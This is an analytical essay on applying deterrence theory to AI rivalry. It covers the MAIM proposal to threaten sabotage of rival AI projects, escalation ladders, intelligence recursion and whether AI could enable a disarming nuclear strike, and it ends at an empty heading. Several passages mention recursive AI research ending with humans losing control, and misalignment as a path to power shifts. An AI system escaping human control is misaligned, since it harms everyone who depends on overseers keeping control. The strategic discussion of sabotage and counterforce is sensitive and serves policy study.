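# Credible, targeted threats to deter a rival state from dominating through AI

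## What deterrence is and why it is being applied to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become an object of rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, and some strategists think the rivalry could end with one permanent winner. On their view, a state that pulls far enough ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its will on all others and keep that position. The technology they have most in mind is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare a state with sole possession of it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.)

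A state that believes this and expects to come second has few attractive choices. It can try to catch up or negotiate limits, and if neither looks promising, it can attack. It can also threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project if the rival bids for dominance, and hope never to have to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the condition in which every leading state faces such a threat mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Whether such a threat could work is a question about deterrence, which has some seventy years of theory behind it, most of it from the study of nuclear weapons.

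### How a deterrent threat works

Deterrence means persuading another party not to do something by making it expect that the act would fail or do it more harm than good. The idea predates nuclear weapons. In Osinga and Sweijs's *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2021), the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman traces it to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who supposed that criminals weigh punishment against gain and proposed the word "determent". The economist Thomas Schelling did much to turn it into a theory of international conflict. His *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing what it expects one to do. Deterrence relies on the threat of force and succeeds only if the force is never used. It also presupposes some common interest, such as avoiding a collision, because two parties bent on each other's destruction have nothing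 to bargain over.

The target of a threat has two options, to defy it or to comply, and Schaub (2009) treats the decision as a comparison of their expected values. Let *p* be the chance that the forbidden act succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *C* the cost of the threatened punishment, *q* the chance that the punishment really follows, and *V* the value of complying. The threat works when

*pG* − *qC* < *V*

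Deterrence by denial changes the first term by making the act likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment changes the second by imposing costs beyond the failure of the act. For a parked car, denial can take the form of cameras, anti-theft devices or an empty back seat, which lead a thief to expect failure or a poor haul, as Swan explains in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*. The prospect of prison is punishment, and it can deter even a thief who is sure he can break in.

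Taiwan is the military example of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States tries to deter China from a large-scale attack on the island. Weapons that help Taiwan's forces defeat a landing deter by denial. The threat of severe economic sanctions deters by punishment, because sanctions would hurt China even if the landing succeeded.

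An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose success is worth 100 to the target, complying is worth 20, and the act has a 60% chance of success if nobody interferes. Defiance is then worth 60, so the target goes ahead. If denial cuts the chance of success to 10%, defiance is worth only 10 and the target holds back. A punishment of 50 has the same effect if the target is certain of it, but if the target thinks it is only 50% likely, defiance is worth 35 and the target goes ahead. Now suppose success is worth 1,000, as lasting dominance might be to a government. Even with the same denial, defiance is worth 100, which is still more than complying, so the target goes ahead. Much of the argument about deterring AI projects concerns this last case.

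Strategists have mostly trusted denial more than punishment. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute long close to the US military, reviews the classic studies in "Understanding Deterrence", which Osinga and Sweijs reprint. Forces in an attacker's path are hard to misread, but an attacker may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that risks a wider war. Denial can also deter without being complete. Glenn Snyder, one of the first theorists of the distinction, argued in 1959 that American troops in Europe could not have stopped a full Soviet attack but still deterred one, because they ruled out a quick and easy victory and made American escalation more likely. That case gives only limited support to the idea of deterring with partial sabotage, because the weak denial in Europe was backed by the threat of nuclear punishment.

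Every quantity in the comparison is the target's own estimate, which is why Mazarr calls perceptions the dominant variable. In 1941, Japan's leaders believed their country faced ruin unless they acted, and they convinced themselves they could win a war against the United States. States in that frame of mind become almost impossible to deter. A government convinced that the loser of an AI race will live at the winner's mercy may be close to the same frame of mind.

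### Credibility, red lines and assurance

A credible threat is one that its target believes the other side is able and willing to carry out. A state may have the means to destroy a data center but be unwilling to face the consequences, so the target will try to guess whether it would act. A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of pedestrians who stop trucks by walking out in front of them.

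The target also has to know the red line, which is the act or threshold that would trigger the response. The United States declined to say plainly what it would do before North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and again before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Mazarr holds that this let both attackers imagine they could succeed without a decisive American response. But a state that announces a red line must prepare to enforce it, and the announcement can sour relations with a rival that may never have meant to cross it.

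A threat also needs an assurance, stated or implied, that a state which complies will not be harmed anyway. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that standing still is safe. In the numbers above, a target that expects the punishment of 50 whatever it does values compliance at minus 30 and defiance at 10, so it has reason to commit the act the threat was meant to prevent. Schelling saw the same danger in a great capacity for surprise attack, because an opponent that fears losing its weapons may strike first.

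That fear is the motive for preemption, which means attacking an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival that is not about to strike from becoming stronger later. Sabotage of an AI project would normally be preventive, since the rival has attacked nobody and the harm lies in what it might do with the finished system. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents for such thinking. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. A deterrent threat against an AI project threatens a preventive attack only if the rival crosses the line, so carrying out the attack would mean that deterrence had failed.

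### Stopping a project that is already running

Deterrence uses a threat to keep another party from starting something, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses a threat to make another party start or stop doing something. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes them by whether they uphold the status quo, as deterrence does, or try to change it. In Schelling's illustration, a driver who has parked across a road to deter others from passing needs to do nothing more, because anyone who wants to get through must decide whether to collide. Someone who wants to compel the parked driver to move must drive toward the car so fast that stopping becomes impossible and only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

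Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, and his reasons apply to AI with little change. The side that compels has to move first. Often it can commit itself to an action only by starting it, so it must be able to sustain that action until the pressure works. It has to set a deadline that leaves the rival enough time to comply but not so much that the rival has no need to. It also has to specify how much it wants, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. Its assurances are also harder to believe. A state that stays behind a line sees the promise kept every day it remains unharmed, but a state that gives up one mile has no proof that a demand for a second won't follow.

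AI research is under way in both countries, so the same threat can be deterrence or compellence. A threat against a step that nobody has yet taken, such as handing all AI research to AI systems with no human researchers involved, is deterrence. A threat against a training run in progress is a demand to halt it, and Schelling noted that an attempt to "deter" the continuance of something takes on much of the character of compellence. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as MIRI points out, the automation of AI research advances in small steps and has no obvious starting point.

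Schelling added that some activities are discrete enough for a simple demand. A state can order an end to spy flights, or to fishing within twelve miles of its coast, and both sides will know what compliance looks like. Support for insurgents is complex, ill defined and hard to observe, and AI research looks more like this. Compliance would also have to last. If the target must give up an activity permanently, the threatening side needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. A laboratory that shuts down a project under pressure could restart it later, because it still has its staff and what they have learned.

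Lonergan doubts for related reasons that threats can prevent the development of superintelligence, and thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more plausible. The threatening state can hardly describe a capability that does not yet exist, or name reliable signs that a rival is close to it. And if everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be severe enough to dissuade a rival from pursuing it. She does allow that a credible threat to what AI development depends on, such as power supplies, data centers and access to advanced chips, could affect a rival's calculations, and proposals like MAIM rely on this possibility.

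### The nuclear model

Most writers on the subject start from the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic device in 1949, and both superpowers soon moved on to thermonuclear weapons that could destroy whole cities. In the mid-1950s, as Freedman recounts, RAND analysts showed that two such arsenals might not produce the uneasy but durable peace many people expected. A well-designed first strike on the opponent's nuclear weapons could leave it unable to retaliate, which would give each side a reason to fire early. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It came mainly from missile submarines, which were hard for an enemy to find. Once both sides had this capability, neither could win a nuclear war by starting one. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, and the superpowers consolidated it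 in arms control agreements.

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on mutual assured destruction, but MAIM lacks the feature that made the nuclear balance steady. Mutual assured destruction restrains the use of weapons that both sides already have, and a state with a second-strike capability can wait because its submarines would survive an attack. A state that watches a rival approach superintelligence may not be able to wait. If the finished system could neutralise its forces, the state could no longer carry out its threat once the project succeeded, so it has to act beforehand and on incomplete evidence. Sabotage confined to an AI project is also a form of denial and far less terrible than the loss of cities, so a rival is more likely to believe the threat but also more willing to risk it.

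Time also helped the nuclear balance. Freedman argues that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, long established and tied to vital interests, and warns against expecting much from threats that governments hastily make for one-off situations. He adds that the record is hard to learn from, because when nothing happens, the threat may have worked or the other side may never have intended to act.

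### Seven conditions for success

Abecassis condensed the theory into a checklist for MIRI in April 2025, drawing on Mazarr among others. Put as questions about a threat against an AI project, his seven conditions are these:

1. Is it impossible to take the forbidden act without crossing the red line?
2. Can the threatening state monitor the red line?
3. Can it communicate the red line clearly?
4. Does the threatened state believe that the other side has the capability to carry out the threat?
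5. Does it believe that the other side has the will?
6. Does the threatened cost outweigh the net gain that the threatened state expects from the act?
7. Is the threatened state responsive enough to costs and benefits?

The last condition requires only that the government weigh consequences at all when it decides, not that it be perfectly rational. The seven conditions do not include assurance, though Abecassis mentions it at the end of his essay as a topic for further research. Schelling, Mazarr and Lonergan all treat assurance as part of what makes a threat work, so an eighth condition belongs on the list: the threatened state must believe that it will be left alone if it complies.

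In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. This makes the United States the more likely target of such a threat and China the more likely country to make one, although MIRI expects each to both make and face threats. Private firms own the projects, and Lonergan notes that the threat may have to deter a company whose interests differ from its government's.

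## How AI could give one state a decisive advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when its technological and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, opens with this definition. The definition concerns ability, so a state could have the advantage and decline to use it. Its rivals would still have reason to worry, because a later government might use it. A state that is richer and better armed than all others does not have the advantage if some rival can still safely refuse its demands.

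Most people who expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage imagine the same sequence. AI systems take over AI research, and the leader's head start grows. The leader then uses its better AI to develop new weapons or grow its economy much faster, until even a nuclear-armed rival can't resist it. The leader achieves dominance only if every step succeeds.

### How a lead of months could become one of years

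Hendrycks and colleagues call the first step an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human researchers. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and a developer who makes 10,000 copies of it. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume a far smaller effect on overall progress. They assume a tenfold speedup, which would still fit ten years of AI development into one.

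There is a good reason for the distance between a million and ten. Research needs experiments, and experiments take time however fast the researchers think. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slow parts of a job limit the whole. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k*, the overall speedup is

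1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k* of 100, *a* must be about 91% for the whole to go ten times faster. If AI speeds up only half the work, the whole goes at most twice as fast, no matter how many copies run. The tenfold figure therefore holds only if AI can accelerate nearly all of AI research, including most of the time spent waiting for experiments.

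Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its recursion begins. By the time the follower reaches the same starting point, the leader has spent seven months moving at ten times the old speed, which puts it 70 months of ordinary progress ahead, or nearly six years. If the follower can't start its own recursion, perhaps for lack of chips, the gap after a full year is more than nine years of ordinary progress. A follower that does start one stays seven months behind on the calendar, since it can cover the same ground just as quickly. The fear is that the leader could do something irreversible in those seven months. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first-mover advantage might last for years or indefinitely. They also think a recursion at full speed would most likely end with humans losing control of it, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

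In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the role of coding agents as arguably the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle. Forecasts in this area quickly become outdated. In 2026, pimpale wrote that AI systems could reliably do tasks of about an hour and expected them to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This automation is not recursive as long as human researchers remain part of the process.

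The size of the American head start is harder to establish. The seven-month figure comes from pimpale, who gives no source for it and thinks the lead could easily reverse because China has more of the industrial capacity needed to make chips and power data centers. A lead of some months fits the gap between public models, but the gap between unreleased ones could be different. The two countries may also differ in how strongly they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

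The seven-month calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unlikely. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues review expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and Stokes advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are close together today largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. Governments could stop this once they treat AI as a matter of national security. If recursion sped up progress tenfold, a rival that always stole the newest system one month late would stay ten months of ordinary progress behind, and it would still need enough chips to run thousands of copies.

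The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds imitation into a RAND model of a leader and a follower. One part of the model estimates how fast the technology gap would feed its own growth if only the leader had automated its AI research:

growth rate = *r* × *w* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly rate of AI software progress, equivalent to a doubling about every six months. Automation multiplies that rate by *m*, and *w* is the share of software progress that matters for the overall quality of the technology. *r* is the share of the extra speed that remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. Sytsma sets *m* at 4, *w* at a half and *r* at a quarter, which gives a rate of about 0.5 a year. If *r* were one-twentieth, the rate would be only about 0.1. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity, so the model can show how much imitation matters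 but not how much to expect.

### New weapons and faster growth

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the possible military gains into two levels. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might come from a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. It would require something like sensors that expose submarines anywhere in the ocean, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

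In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon explains why the nuclear balance matters so much. Without nuclear weapons, an intense conflict between major powers resembles a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. Between nuclear powers, it resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has 2% of China's population, 7% of America's and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal keeps it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a state with dominance below the nuclear level might seize marginal territory from a nuclear rival, but it could not safely demand the rival's submission.

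Economic growth is a slower route to dominance. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that once robots can do physical work, growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade at most the leaders' economies would dwarf the rest. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first is about ten times as large after ten years. Aschenbrenner pictured factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The Forethought essay adds that a country could outgrow the rest of the world without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Rivals who wanted to deter this would struggle to specify which act would trigger their threats.

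Sytsma ran thousands of simulations to see when an early lead lasts. The two economies drifted back toward parity in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the scenario. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. Technology was self-improving in 96% of the hundredfold cases. Sytsma drew the parameter that governs self-improvement uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero produces it, so more than 60% of all runs had it from the start. Even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would give rivals a long time to respond. Sytsma also warns that economic dominance does not in itself give a state the power to coerce others.

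### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

The strongest version of the fear therefore depends on AI defeating a rival's second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this prospect in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Lalwani said a state could do this in three ways. It could destroy the rival's entire arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles the rival launches.

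China's arsenal illustrates how reliable a disarming first strike would have to be. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 31. If each warhead independently had a 95% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be practically zero. A 50% chance of destroying them all would require a probability of about 99.9% for each one. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, in which case a strike that destroyed 95% would leave more than 50.

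Real warheads would often survive or be destroyed together, because many share a storage site. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, so an attacker with good intelligence would have far fewer than 620 places to hit. A surviving warhead would also be useless without a missile to carry it. But an attacker that overlooked one depot would leave every warhead inside it intact.

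Surviving warheads also have to get past missile defences. The United States has 44 interceptors, by pimpale's count, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If China launched all 31 surviving warheads on separate missiles and the United States used its 13 spare interceptors for second shots, about 11 warheads would get through.

In the same essay, pimpale argues in detail that AI could close these gaps even without superintelligence. Most of the systems needed for a disarming strike exist in some form but are too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers. If AI did most of the design and integration work, pimpale argues, a superpower could afford thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are on their airfields and most missile submarines are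 in port, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a response. Missile defences would intercept any surviving missiles that were launched. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop this capability in two to five years.

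Submarines are the biggest obstacle to such a plan. As Winter-Levy explains, the search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the low-frequency sound that travels far arrives distorted and mixed with other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining data from thousands of sensors, underwater drones and satellites to pick out faint signatures that human analysts miss. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, missing a single one could ruin the attack.

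Some evidence, however, suggests that missile submarines may not guarantee a state's ability to retaliate. In the 1980s, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines without modern AI, according to pimpale. China's submarines may also be a weaker guarantee than they appear. Some American officials say the boats carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but Kristensen and colleagues have found no confirmation. If the warheads stay ashore in peacetime, a surprise attacker would not need to find the submarines.

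Mobile launchers are a better target for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an image-recognition system. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the search area, and perhaps the area to be attacked, by orders of magnitude. But the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, buy faster trucks and move the launchers at night or under cloud cover.

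Fearon considers a near-perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. A defender would have to track hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, along with large numbers of decoys. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a state that no longer trusted its missiles could hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. This would preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous.

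Command networks may offer the attacker its best chance. Most weapons cannot reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but the people inside still have to communicate with the forces that would retaliate. Fearon recommends printing codes on paper and stricter air-gapping, which keeps a system physically separate from outside networks. He also points out that a disabled network can recover. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

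Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, and its thousands of uncertain steps must all succeed together on the first attempt. With 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, everything would work only 37% of the time. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could estimate the true odds without data from earlier attempts. Lalwani asks whether, if advisers told a president that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty, the president would believe it firmly enough to start a nuclear war.

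Most of these doubts assume that the defender has time to adapt. China seems willing to adapt. Its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that since the 1960s the force's size and shape have followed Chinese leaders' judgements about who their main adversary is. If so, China would probably respond to an American AI lead that seemed to threaten its arsenal by enlarging the arsenal or putting it on higher alert. But the arsenal can grow only so fast. Kristensen and colleagues think China's stocks of weapons material could support about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and that adding another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production.

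Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage depends largely on whether it advances faster than rivals can respond. Winter-Levy accepts that a very rapid advance could open windows of vulnerability, and he distinguishes changes that rivals can see from those they can't. Filling the ocean with sensors or space with interceptors takes years of visible construction, whereas better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects requires no construction, and rivals might never learn of it. The pimpale essay grants that defenders have good options but holds that an attacker with stronger AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next.

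These technical points reflect a disagreement about how to reason about superintelligence. Fearon argues that if we may assume it has any ability that physics allows, no defence is conceivable and useful discussion ends. The only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, and even racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin toss, so it could not know in advance which line of attack the coin would select. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's military options to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is stronger as long as new weapons must pass through factories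 and shipyards that rivals can watch, but his list of countermeasures offers little comfort against a method that nobody has thought of.

### Turning capability into power

Even a state with far better AI would have to put it to use. Stokes argues that success in building AGI would not convert automatically into dominance, because the system must perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it won't. He names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

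- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects.

AGI could weaken the state that develops it first. A government that lost control of its system would have gained little advantage, and Stokes thinks the United States should prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society so that social cohesion does not deteriorate.

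Fearon also sees organisations as a source of delay. AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people, many with conflicting interests, would still have to set up the factories, agree on thousands of details and retrain the armed forces. Automation could remove some of those people from the process, but the political choices would remain. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because, according to Winter-Levy, its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Later it lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These cases show that superior technology does not guarantee political control, but they would not reassure a government whose nuclear weapons no longer deterred attack, because its safety would depend on its rival's restraint.

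### What leaders believe about the advantage

Governments will have to decide how to respond long before anyone can settle these arguments. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the pace of progress toward AGI and its real consequences matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about them. Decision-makers could underestimate or overestimate the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes them less likely to attack anyone over it. But they also warn that fears of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Some leaders already talk as though AI will give the winner a decisive advantage. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

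The belief that AI could give one state a decisive advantage can make a threat against an AI project more credible, but it can also make the threatened state more willing to continue the project. If China's leaders doubted that American AI could ever disarm them, the United States would have little reason to think they would risk a war to stop it. If both governments were convinced of the danger, the Chinese threat would be easier to believe, but American leaders would also see more to gain from the project and might accept more sabotage and a greater risk of war to complete it.

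## Who has proposed such threats and what governments have done

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, brought the idea of bombing data centers to stop dangerous AI to a wide audience in *Time* magazine. His concern was extinction rather than dominance. He argued that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, whichever country built it. He wanted an international ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use and no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement assembled a forbidden cluster of chips, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear powers should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

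As a deterrent, this threat has an advantage over most later proposals because the ban would also bind the states that enforce it, so a country that complied would not be letting a rival get ahead. But the leading AI powers would have to agree to the ban first, and the threat would then apply mainly to smaller holdouts. Two years later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang addressed the harder case of a superpower that refuses to stop.

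### The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the project succeeds and the rival keeps control of the system, other states lose their security and perhaps their nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control, the system may endanger everybody, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be fairly easy because advanced AI depends on a small number of very large, exposed facilities. They conclude that any aggressive bid for sole dominance will meet with preventive sabotage, and that a government that foresees this will hold back.

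Under this reasoning, Chinese officials can agree to sabotage an American project even if they disagree about whether the Americans could control superintelligence. But the reasoning assumes that the project would produce superintelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the scheme, doubt that one country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) They add that most of the leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and that a state cannot base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong about what will follow.

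The threatened sabotage comes in degrees. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild to severe, which has five rungs:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, which degrades the project without announcing itself.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the infrastructure that serves them.
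4. Physical attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The ladder lets a state choose the mildest step that will work. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to apply pressure in stages so that each step shows the rival growing alarm and a willingness to go further. Even a rival determined to continue would then learn which methods carry the most risk, and might choose slower and safer ones.

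A standoff in which each side can wreck the other's laboratories could easily go wrong, and much of the original paper is about how to make it more stable. Governments would make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They would improve their cyberweapons to avoid needing bombs, and build large data centers far from cities in case bombs were used anyway. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal little else about a site, would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data center running ordinary chatbots. Controls on chips would keep the most powerful systems away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which the threat might not deter.

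Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and so left themselves open to retaliation. Such restraint is harder to practise with AI, because laboratories need good security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and most of what keeps out a thief also keeps out a foreign saboteur. Preventing such theft is another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Private companies would also have reason to refuse, since their owners would be paying for hardware that the government wanted to leave exposed.

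### What states will do and what they should do

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a prediction and a recommendation, and the two need different evidence. The prediction is that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and say the AI superpowers are already in this situation. The recommendation is that governments accept the situation and manage it by agreeing on escalation ladders, discussing red lines and opening their projects to inspection.

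Critics have questioned the prediction, arguing that governments may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments don't need great foresight, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it every day. This is convincing for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It is less convincing for the higher rungs, where a president or party leader would have to go beyond this routine work and approve an act that might start a war.

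Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to change as security officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right. Data centers are already vulnerable, so rivals have the opportunity to act on a threat, but their willingness to do so still depends on this predicted change of opinion.

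The advice to announce such threats depends heavily on the forecast that states would resort to sabotage anyway. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to sabotage another country's research is unilateral and coercive, and that a state might attack too soon on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and the threat is a form of self-defence. They also say that any race to superintelligence carries a danger of premature attacks, with or without MAIM. This second reply works if the forecast is right, because explicit rules could then only make a bad situation more orderly. If the forecast is wrong, a government that announced such a threat would create a new danger of war. Someone could also accept the forecast and reject the advice, on the view that covert sabotage is less likely to escalate than a public doctrine that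 commits leaders to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to cooperation. They argue that states will not rush to allow inspections without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage would give them one. The inspections could then support an agreement that both sides can enforce.

### How the scheme differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the comparison is limited. Under MAIM, a state interferes with a rival's project as soon as it believes the project threatens its survival, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They therefore consider objections that it lacks a secure second strike or reliable retaliation misplaced, and think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a better comparison. They call this interference preemption,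 a word that fits only if a rival close to superintelligence is already an imminent threat. The choice of word matters because governments have generally found preemption easier to justify than prevention.

They also hold that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. Nuclear retaliation is useless against the wrong country, but sabotage lowers a project's chance of success no matter who is behind it, so a government only has to expect that somebody will interfere to be deterred from starting. This is correct as long as the sabotage works purely by denial. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, which requires the rival to know at least that the damage was deliberate. If a training run fails for no visible reason, the engineers may repair the fault and carry on.

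Mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They argue that it could be useful even if it did not stop superintelligence, because a rival forced to protect its data centers would have less to spend on research and would reveal its intentions by choosing protection over negotiation.

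### The CNAS report and its headlines

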